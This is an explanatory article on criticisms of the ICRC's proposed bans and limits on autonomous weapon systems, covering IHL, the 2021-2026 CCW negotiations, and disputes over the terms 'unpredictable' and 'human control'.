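# Criticisms of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapons

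## What the Red Cross proposes and why

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation founded in 1863 and based in Geneva. It assists victims of armed conflict, and its work gave rise to the Geneva Conventions, the best-known treaties of the law of war. The ICRC (2021) also counts promoting and strengthening that law among its tasks. Lawyers call it international humanitarian law (IHL). It limits how the parties to a conflict may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting or have stopped taking part. Only states can make such rules, but the ICRC does preparatory work for them, as it has done before for rules on particular weapons.

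On 12 May 2021 the ICRC asked states to adopt new, legally binding rules on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which select and strike targets without further human intervention after a person activates them. The rules would ban two kinds of AWS and restrict all others. The ICRC had voiced concern about these weapons since 2011 and had urged states to agree on limits since 2015, but until 2021 it left open whether the limits should be law, policy standards or shared practice (ICRC 2021, background paper). Some governments resist the call for binding law more firmly than any other part of the position.

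### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025, gives the fullest statement of the definition. It defines an AWS as a weapon that selects one or more targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors register signs such as heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or a radar signal. The weapon strikes if the reading fits a "target profile", a generalised pattern that stands for a type of target, such as the infrared signature and speed of a certain military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular object that the weapon hits, and does not know exactly when or where it will strike. Under a quick test in the 2021 background paper, a weapon is not an AWS if a person chose the specific target, however much computing the weapon contains.

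The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, so it covers some old and simple devices. Mines meet it because the victim's weight or a passing vehicle sets them off. Sensor-fused munitions, which fire when their own sensors detect a target such as a tank, also qualify, as do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. The ICRC also lists close-in weapon systems, which are rapid-firing guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship or base, and active protection systems, which defend tanks in a similar way.

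A weapon is not an AWS just because other functions are autonomous, as when a drone navigates by itself or a missile locks on to a target its operator has already chosen. The definition also excludes software that suggests targets or courses of action to a human commander, even if it relies on AI. The ICRC deals with these decision-support tools separately.

The difference between remote-controlled and autonomous weapons can be small in practice. Many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets, and the ICRC observed in 2021 that a software upgrade, or just a change of military doctrine, would let them fire without an operator. Its example was the "sentry guns" at certain borders and bases, which picked out people by themselves but, as far as the ICRC knew, still needed an operator to authorise each use of force. Manufacturers had already offered versions that didn't need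 this authorisation.

### How armed forces use these weapons today

According to the ICRC, armed forces already tightly restrict how they use most AWS. They generally use them against missiles, radars, warships and other clearly military objects. Most of the weapons run in autonomous mode only for short periods, and many stay in one place. Armed forces mostly use them where there are no civilians, or put up barriers and warning signs to keep civilians out. An operator nearly always watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. Armies have laid them with far less restraint, and the harm to civilians led states to adopt separate treaties on them.

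In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, apart from anti-personnel landmines. Five years later, experts still had no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting humans, according to *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, a report for the news agency AFP (Larson, 2026).

The ICRC concludes from this record that limits are workable, because armed forces already observe them, but fragile, because nothing in the technology requires them. The background paper lists why armed forces want more autonomy: faster targeting, control of an area without posting soldiers in it, attacks that continue when an enemy jams the radio link, and more weapons per operator. Each of these advantages gives forces a reason to use the weapons over wider areas, for longer and with less supervision. Larson reports that by August 2026 Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's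 unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, was telling reporters that forces already used AWS in "broader environments", with more risk to civilians.

### The rules that already apply

Three IHL rules on attacks matter most here. Distinction requires the parties to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. It also protects anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight because of surrender, wounds or capture). Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions put these two rules into practice. Those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible care to spare civilians, for example by verifying the target, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. IHL also bans weapons that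 are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that nobody can aim at a particular military objective, or whose effects nobody can keep within the limits the law sets.

The parties to the main weapons treaty discussed below reaffirmed in 2019 that IHL applies to AWS. The ICRC argues that IHL binds people and that a machine cannot take over a commander's legal judgement. But once an AWS is active, no person decides on each strike. In the ICRC's view, the commander must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The March 2026 edition of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* reaches this conclusion by treating each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that lawyers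 disagree about when an "attack" begins and ends.

A commander can make such a judgement only if the number of possible outcomes is small. Most of the proposed limits, including the one on types of target, follow from this. A warship is a "military objective by nature", meaning it is military in itself, and it will almost certainly still be one an hour after launch. A civilian lorry is a lawful target only while enemy forces use it for military action. They may stop using it before the weapon strikes. A farmer may also be driving an identical lorry on the same road, and a sensor cannot tell the two apart by shape.

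### The three recommendations

The ICRC's recommendations of May 2021 are these:

1. A ban on unpredictable AWS. These are systems whose design or manner of use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects.
2. A ban on anti-personnel AWS, meaning those that someone designs or uses to apply force against persons.
3. Limits on the design and use of every other AWS, in some combination. The limits concern the type of target (for instance, only military objectives by nature); the duration, geographical area and scale of use, so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack; the situation (for instance, only where there are no civilians or civilian objects); and the relation between human and machine, so that people can supervise effectively, intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

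Both bans cover use as well as design. A system built to hit vehicles would fall under the second ban if a commander set it to target people.

The wording of the limits has become stricter since 2021, which gives critics who already consider them too strict more to object to. The original text used "such as" to introduce the absence of civilians as an example of a limit on situations of use. The executive summary that the ICRC added in March 2026 uses "namely" instead, which reads as a requirement. In the summary, the ICRC also asks for self-destruction or self-neutralisation "where necessary".

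The ICRC does not propose banning all autonomous weapons. It says so in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 leaflet for diplomats, and Gisel repeated it that August. A ship's close-in gun that fired only at incoming missiles, under supervision on the open sea, would remain lawful so long as its crew could predict what it would do. A small armed drone that used facial recognition to find and kill individuals by itself would not. Presenting the position to diplomats in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, said the proposals leave states free to use digital technology in other ways, such as to make weapons more precise or to help people decide.

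### The grounds for them

The ICRC gives humanitarian, legal and ethical reasons. Its humanitarian concern is unintended harm that no one can stop in time. Maurer asked his audience to imagine a weapon whose sensor reacts to civilian buses because they resemble troop transports, and which keeps hitting buses over a wide area while the user cannot switch it off. He also warned that a conflict could escalate because there is no time to halt an exchange of fire.

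The ICRC's legal case against unpredictable autonomous weapons rests largely on existing law. If users cannot tell what will trigger a strike, they cannot direct the weapon at a military objective, and the ICRC likens the result to "blind firing". It concludes that IHL already outlaws such weapons and that a treaty would clarify which ones they are. Weapons that target people raise a different legal problem, because whether someone may lawfully be attacked depends on their conduct and intent. A civilian can join the fighting and leave it again, and a wounded soldier can surrender in many ways. The ICRC doubts that any target profile could capture this, and finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. This is a weaker claim than saying that every use would be illegal.

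The case for the second ban therefore depends more on ethical arguments. The ICRC holds that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies. It argues that weapons and software have no moral agency, so killing without effective human deliberation involves no morally responsible decision and does not recognise the dignity of the person killed. Such killing also removes the chance that a soldier will hold fire even when the law would permit the shot. The background paper applies these concerns to every AWS that endangers people, and describes them as most acute when people are the target.

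The ICRC rejects the argument, often made by proponents of AWS, that machines will comply with IHL better than humans do. It argues that humans fight in both cases, so the proper comparison is between people who use weapons against targets they have specifically chosen and people who use them against targets they have not. In its view, any difficulty commanders now have in foreseeing the effects of an attack is greater when they have not chosen the specific targets.

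### The Geneva talks

States have discussed AWS since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 128 parties. The CCW consists of a general framework and five protocols, each on a type of weapon. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the parties can add more protocols. Protocol IV of 1995 banned blinding laser weapons before their use had spread, and the ICRC often cites it as the model for AWS.

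A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a working group open to all the parties, did the detailed work on AWS. It produced eleven guiding principles in 2019, and from 2024 to 2026 it drafted a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, which delegates called the "rolling text" while revising it. The draft follows the same two-tier approach as the ICRC, with bans on some AWS and restrictions on the rest. The ICRC wanted states to strengthen the text and use it as the basis for a new protocol.

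Both the GGE and the conferences of the parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a result that all the others want. UNODA (2026) describes consensus as the traditional aim of UN disarmament negotiations generally, whatever the formal voting rules. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks for campaigners, complains that states have used consensus as a veto in the CCW.

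The ICRC has twice joined the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in urging states to act. In October 2023 he and Mirjana Spoljaric, Maurer's successor, asked governments to negotiate a binding instrument and to finish by 2026. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* justified the urgency on legal grounds, saying that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views of how the general rules apply to AWS. It also used stronger language than the 2021 position, calling it "unacceptably dangerous" to let machine-learning algorithms control autonomous weapons. The two leaders renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, when their deadline had nearly run out. According to the ICRC's text of the statement, they warned that the world was now "dangerously close" to the autonomous targeting of humans by machines, and urged states to open negotiations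 at the CCW's Review Conference that November. States did not open negotiations there, and Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

When the ICRC announced its position in 2021, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One (2021) that it drew on the views of both advocacy groups, some of which wanted a total ban, and the US government, which relied on compliance with existing law. Some states have since argued that a new treaty is unnecessary because existing international humanitarian law is enough if armed forces apply it properly. Some lawyers argue that terms such as "unpredictable" and "human control" are too vague for a commander or a court to apply. Some campaigners say that the proposed bans leave too many dangerous weapons lawful, while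 other critics think that a ban on targeting people already forbids too much.

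## States that say existing law is enough

Russia made this objection in September 2026, when the parties to the CCW met in Geneva to prepare for the Review Conference. According to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the Russian delegate argued that IHL applies in full to weapons that use AI and that nobody has made a convincing case for adding preventive bans or restrictions. The delegate also claimed that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm that IHL exists to prevent. Russia accepts that human control helps to keep such weapons within the law, but it wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. The statement opposed new rules in general and did not mention the ICRC.

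The United States wants much the same outcome as Russia. It largely favours letting individual states impose their own controls in line with IHL, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It has done more than Russia to spell out what it thinks the law requires. In 2023 the United States and several allies, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, gave the GGE draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles would prohibit weapons designed to attack civilians and weapons whose incidental harm to civilians would always be excessive. Using such weapons is already unlawful, so these prohibitions add little to the law. The rest of the draft applies distinction, proportionality and precautions to autonomous weapons, with practical measures such as legal reviews and training.

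The two sides disagree over a treaty but are closer on practical limits. In May 2023 the GGE agreed by consensus, with Russia and the United States taking part, that states should "when necessary" limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage, and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The ICRC's third recommendation contains nearly the same list. But the ICRC wants these limits to be obligations, whereas under the 2023 wording each armed force judges when they are necessary.

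Other governments took less definite positions in 2026. At the September meeting, the United Kingdom asked for a new mandate that would build on the GGE's work and preserve consensus. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. The United Kingdom did not join them. China supported developing rules further within the CCW, provided every party could accept the mandate.

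### What "enough" could mean

A state that says existing law is enough may mean only that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. It may mean that IHL's limits on these weapons are already clear and that states understand them the same way. Or it may mean that no rules beyond IHL are needed.

Nobody in Geneva disputes that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and the ICRC bases much of its own case on it. In its June 2026 leaflet, the ICRC accepts that IHL already restricts these weapons but says the law "does not provide all the answers".

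It is much more doubtful that the limits set by existing law are clear and shared. Suppose a commander sends twenty loitering munitions to destroy radars along a front over six hours, and one of them hits a minor radar beside an occupied house. If the whole operation is one attack, the commander weighs the expected civilian deaths against the value of suppressing the enemy's air defences. If each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, the expected deaths in that house must be proportionate to the value of destroying one minor radar. Several NATO states declared, when they ratified the 1977 protocol that codifies the proportionality rule, that they measure military advantage from an attack as a whole. States that define the attack differently could apply existing law in good faith and reach opposite answers.

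Russia's position makes the difficulty worse, because if human control helps to ensure compliance and each state decides what control consists of, states have no common standard for judging one another. Austria warned the September meeting that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. The same worry was behind the joint call of 2023.

Some scholars reply that lawyers can clear up such disagreements without a treaty. Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, made an early case for this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013), which answered a call by Human Rights Watch for a complete ban. He distinguished between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of a weapon. He thought a ban was premature because a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still be lawful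 in a tank battle in an empty desert. This is a good argument against a total ban, which the ICRC does not propose. It also lends some support to the ICRC's limits on where forces may use these weapons, since the use in his example is lawful because of where it happens.

Charles Trumbull argued in *Autonomous Weapons: How Existing Law Can Regulate Future Weapons* (2020) that states can adapt rules written for human soldiers to autonomous weapons through interpretation. This is plausible, as states have adapted the same rules to aircraft and missiles. But if the rules need adapting, their application is not yet settled. States would still have to agree on the adaptation and decide whether to record it in a treaty or a non-binding document.

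### Erosion and the older bans

The ICRC argues for going beyond existing law partly because of what may happen without a treaty. According to the ICRC, Guterres and Spoljaric warned in their August 2026 appeal that the absence of specific rules would allow practices that erode IHL's protections. This can happen because what states do, and what they claim the law allows, helps to determine how others interpret treaties and customary law. If several armed forces release autonomous weapons over towns and defend this as lawful, that interpretation becomes more widely accepted. A treaty would slow this only to the extent that the states responsible joined it or felt pressure to follow it, and the most likely users include states that oppose a treaty.

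The ICRC also appeals to precedent, since states have added specific bans to general law before. The earliest example is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. An army could use such bullets to blow up ammunition wagons, but an ordinary bullet was enough to disable a soldier, and an explosive one only made the wound worse. The declaration's preamble also stated the general principle that weapons should not uselessly aggravate suffering, so the principle and the specific ban entered treaty law together. The weight limit became outdated when air forces began firing explosive bullets at aircraft. States came to accept this, though the objection to using them against people remained. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become outdated in the same way if it relied on technical thresholds.

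Blinding lasers are a better precedent for the ICRC, because a specific rule banned a weapon that competent lawyers had found lawful under the general rule. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that using lasers against soldiers would not break the general rule against unnecessary suffering, even though the lasers could blind them. Protocol IV of 1995 then banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and the United States joined it in 2009.

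Armies lost little by accepting either ban, though. They gave up a particular way of injuring people and kept artillery shells, laser rangefinders and laser-guided bombs. Autonomy is a way of selecting targets, and armed forces already rely on it in missile defence and want it in many other weapons. The precedents show that a specific ban can be useful even where general law applies, but they give little reason to expect the major military powers to accept this one.

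Russia calls the CCW the best place to discuss autonomous weapons. But the CCW has a separate protocol for each type of weapon it covers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that general rules always suffice. To be consistent, Russia has to argue that autonomous weapons, unlike mines or blinding lasers, pose no problem that needs its own rule.

### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Russia's claim that these weapons can reduce harm has a more detailed American counterpart. In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, the United States described five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

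- Munitions could destroy or disarm themselves instead of remaining dangerous.
- Software could make commanders more aware of civilians and civilian objects.
- Better modelling could improve estimates of an attack's effects.
- Automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement could make strikes more accurate.
- Robots could take risks in place of soldiers, who would then have less need to fire immediately in self-defence.

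Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is autonomous only if it selects and engages targets automatically. Software that maps where civilians are or models a blast advises a human commander, a remote-controlled robot can take risks in place of soldiers, and engineers can fit a self-destruct mechanism to a munition that a person aims. Most of the promised benefits would therefore still be available under the ICRC's rules.

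The evidence for the remaining benefit is indirect. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines might eventually behave better than soldiers because they don't feel anger or need to protect themselves. He cited a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. The survey is good evidence that people break the rules, but it does not measure how often a machine would hit the wrong target.

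The operating record does not settle the matter either, because armed forces have mostly kept these weapons away from civilians. Success under those conditions is weak evidence of how the weapons would perform in a city, and they have made serious errors even when used against military targets. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts how a US Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq in April 2003 and killed its pilot. One accident does not establish an error rate, and no government appears to have published a comparison of civilian harm under similar conditions from autonomous strikes and from strikes on targets that people chose.

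The claimed benefit is therefore possible but unproven. The ICRC's proposed limits on weapons that attack objects could still allow a system that proves more accurate, but its proposed ban on targeting people would apply however well the system performed.

### The September text

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the report to the preparatory committee the following week. He said the agreed elements characterise the weapons, affirm that IHL applies, and require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. They also cover accountability and risk reduction, and require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

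States that call existing law enough thus accepted that it was worth spelling out what the law requires of autonomous weapons, but not that the result should bind them. The GGE's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Its report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements on that basis and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

Austria joined the consensus on the GGE's report but complained about how the group had reached it. It told the committee that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed from a text states had worked on for three years. The outcome fell well below Austria's expectations. It still wanted to use the remaining elements as the basis for negotiations, and argued that another mandate only for discussion would resolve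 none of the open questions. Russia, by contrast, welcomed the consensus and asked for the GGE to be renewed and to remain a forum for discussion.

### The November mandate

Going into the Review Conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The conference decides by consensus, so the supporters could not decide the outcome by majority.

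They also had a draft to work from. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with autonomous weapons, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, as reported by Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The conference then weakened the draft in stages. Løvold, whose newsletter comes from the pro-treaty advocacy group Lex International, reconstructed the main steps:

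| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiations on a "draft protocol", to finish by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

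Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30. Earlier drafts had shown the underlying disagreement more clearly. In one heavily qualified sentence, the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". A state that thinks existing law is enough could accept the first part and argue indefinitely that new rules were not necessary.

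Governments and news agencies described the outcome very differently. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons as a significant step forward. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, paired that release with a Swissinfo report that diplomats had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, which the United States and others had opposed. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described a softened agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

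These accounts are compatible, because states agreed to draft something but left open whether it would be binding or prohibit anything. The verb matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. But its mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva text mentions only an "instrument".

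Russia and the United States can each still block a protocol when the drafting ends. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, a course that Russia had already called counterproductive in September. A treaty made elsewhere would not need Russia's consent, but it would bind Russia only if Russia joined.

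## Whether "unpredictable" and "human control" are clear enough to be law

The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, but it accepted in a 2021 background paper that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to a degree, because the user never knows exactly what they will strike or when. A ban therefore has to specify how much unpredictability is too much. The ICRC's test is whether a weapon's effects can be "sufficiently" understood and predicted, but it does not say how much understanding or foresight is sufficient.

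Arthur Holland Michel had already described the difficulty in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. He argued that autonomous systems are somewhat unpredictable in operation even when they work perfectly, because people send them into situations nobody can fully foresee. He also separated predictability from understandability. Testers may know how often a neural network mistakes a lorry for a tank without knowing why. A simple mine is understandable but unpredictable, since everyone knows how it works but nobody knows who will step on it.

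The ICRC's wording combines predictability and explainability in one test. Its October 2025 paper concludes that a weapon cannot comply with IHL if its user is unable to "understand, predict or explain" its output. Read literally, this rules out an opaque weapon however well it performs in tests. Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers were more cautious in *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021). They found that IHL does not regulate opaque AI directly, though using a fully opaque system could break the law because commanders could not foresee or explain what it did. They also noted that designers may have to trade transparency against performance. If an opaque system hits fewer civilian vehicles than a transparent one, requiring explanation favours the more harmful weapon.

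### Design, use or the user's understanding

Critics can also ask what has to be predictable. The ICRC's answer covers the weapon's design, how a commander uses it and what the commander knows about it.

The design features that most worry the ICRC are learning that continues after launch and swarming, where weapons can interact in ways nobody planned. It considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature, partly because a commander could forecast their behaviour only as a range of probabilities. This is not a strong reason by itself, since gunners also work with probabilities when they estimate how many shells will land within a given distance of the target. A better reason to worry about a weapon that keeps learning is that it may stop behaving as it did in testing, but that applies to far fewer weapons than the word "unpredictable" could cover.

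The ICRC also wants a weapon to be designed so that it can be used lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. The draft that states were discussing in December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems, set a looser test. It prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". A weapon that works in open desert and fails in towns could pass the GGE's test but would fail the ICRC's if its owner expected to use it in towns.

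The ICRC also considers what the commander knows. In its view, a commander who activates a weapon without knowing what besides enemy vehicles could trigger it launches an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon itself is lawful. The commander has to know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception might affect them. The ICRC compares this to knowing whether a guided bomb follows a laser or GPS, since smoke can defeat laser guidance and jamming can defeat GPS. Two officers could therefore launch identical weapons over the same road and only one of them break the law. This is normal for rules on attacks, which often depend on what the attacker knew or should have known. But it means that an inspector could not identify an "unpredictable AWS" by examining the weapon alone.

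### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a loitering munition hunts enemy troop carriers and occasionally mistakes a civilian vehicle for one. The number of mistakes to expect is:

expected false matches = civilian vehicles per square km per hour × area × hours × false-match rate

A commander first uses the weapon over 10 square km of quiet countryside for one hour. Two civilian vehicles per square km pass each hour, and the weapon misidentifies one in a thousand. The expected number of false matches is 2 × 10 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.02. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 2 per cent.

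The commander then uses the same weapon over 50 square km around a town for five hours, with 20 vehicles per square km per hour. The expected number of false matches is now 20 × 50 × 5 × 0.001 = 5, so at least one is almost certain. The expected number is 250 times higher than before, although the weapon has not changed.

This supports the ICRC's limits on area and duration, which directly affect two of the four numbers. The second use also matches a case that the ICRC calls indiscriminate, in which a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers although civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger it. However, the calculation doesn't show where to draw the line. Most people would reject 5, and many would accept 0.02, at least for an important target, but the ICRC's wording doesn't settle whether 0.3 is acceptable.

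The example also shows that "unpredictable" is a poor name for part of the problem. The commander near the town can predict fairly well that there will be about five false matches. The attack is wrong because of the harm the commander expects. Real unpredictability would mean not knowing the false-match rate. If fog raised that rate tenfold without anyone realising, the expected number of false matches in the quiet deployment would be 0.2, but the commander would still believe it was 0.02.

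The GGE's December text was better on this point than the ICRC's formula. It prohibited using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". That wording covers both ignorance of the effects and failure to contain them, but it still sets no numerical threshold.

### "Human control" and the American alternative

Neither the Geneva Conventions nor the 1977 protocol on the conduct of hostilities requires "human control" over weapons in those words. Some delegations opposed the concept for that reason at the GGE's session in March 2026, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The United States rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, in keeping with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

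"Human control" and the American wording about good faith and care can lead to different results. Good faith concerns a commander's honesty, care concerns diligence, and control concerns the link between a person and what the weapon does. An officer might study the test data, honestly conclude that a road is clear of civilians, and launch a weapon that nobody can recall for six hours. If refugees then turn onto the road, the officer has acted in good faith and probably with care, but nobody has control. The American wording is no more precise, because it leaves open how much care is enough.

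The choice of words can also matter outside the Geneva negotiations. Varella cites the alleged terms of a 2026 contract between OpenAI and the US Department of War, which bar the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. If international law contains no such requirement, the protection depends on American rules, which the government can change.

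Supporters of "human control" have struggled to define it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase had won broad support without agreement on what it required. Nine years later, delegates were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) points out that armed forces already spread control across many people. In a planned air strike, staff officers may study and approve the target days ahead, and the pilot may release a GPS-guided bomb through cloud without ever seeing the target. A rule requiring human control therefore has to specify which people must have control and what each of them must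 be able to do.

### Fast machines and trusting operators

A weapon can have a human operator without being under meaningful human control. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) and found that automation had often left operators with a minimal role. The operators formally made the decision, but they lacked the time, information or understanding of the system to question its output. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

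Operators can trust a system too much even without such time pressure. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the results are weak evidence of how often a trained crew would make this mistake. They do suggest that a short course in the technology could increase operators' trust in it without improving their judgement.

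These findings are an objection to any treaty that accepts a human "approve" button as control, but a weaker one to limits set before launch. An officer who confines a weapon to one hour and 10 square km does not need to react quickly for those limits to work.

### The case for keeping the term

The ICRC's main reply is that IHL binds people, and that a person always decides whether to launch, whatever the machine does afterwards. States had provisionally accepted the first point by December 2025, when the draft from the GGE on LAWS placed IHL's obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines".

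This establishes that a person must exercise judgement before launch, but it is less clear that a person must keep control afterwards. A lawyer could argue that the duty to call off an unlawful attack presupposes some means of doing so. Another could answer that the duty applies only while the attack can still be stopped, since nobody can recall an artillery shell. Existing law is therefore an uncertain basis for requiring that people be able to intervene after launch, so states that want this requirement have a reason to write it down.

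Varella recounts that Pakistan made a broader reply in March 2026, arguing that states should ask whether a safeguard can meet the challenges of this century, not whether its wording already appears in IHL. This answers the complaint that the term is new, since every treaty on a new weapon introduces new terms, but not the complaint that it is unclear.

The July 2026 draft of the GGE's report went some way towards answering that. Paragraph 36 broke human judgement and control down into measures, which Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarised on 1 September:

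- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations
- limits on scale, type of target, time, area and number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

A military lawyer can check most of these. The limits on time and area are set before launch, so they still help when events move too fast for an operator. Speed is more of a problem for the last measure, the off switch, which helps only if someone notices the error in time. The December version allowed for this by accepting a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism as an alternative.

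The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), circulated that August, urged states to keep this level of detail. It also asked them to keep paragraph 32, which banned the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and paragraph 39(c), which required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In the ICRC's view, the two paragraphs together put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

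### The last week of drafting

The most direct objection to vague wording concerned paragraph 39(c). On 2 September the United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, though engineers and governments used them widely. It was willing to work with the terms and suggested adding "sufficiently" before "predictable". Australia and Singapore also wanted a qualifier, according to the machine-generated transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

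The next morning the chair circulated a revised draft that no longer contained "explainable". That afternoon the United States said it would prefer to delete the whole subparagraph but was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion because it could not tell what standards the terms set or how they related to IHL. Türkiye asked for a qualifier, arguing that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, including a human operator. Pakistan replied that it was not seeking absolute predictability. Switzerland asked how a force that could not predict a weapon's effects could comply with IHL, for instance when estimating collateral damage. The United Nations transcript shows that Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium and Peru also wanted to keep the concepts.

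They did not succeed. The adopted report omits all four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The main changes between July and the adopted version were these:

| Subject | July draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Technical qualities | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | None of the four |
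| Effects of the weapon | States ensure that people understand them | States ensure that people can understand them |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Ethical considerations | Part of the measures on control | No reference |
| Design and development | States take the rules into account | No reference |

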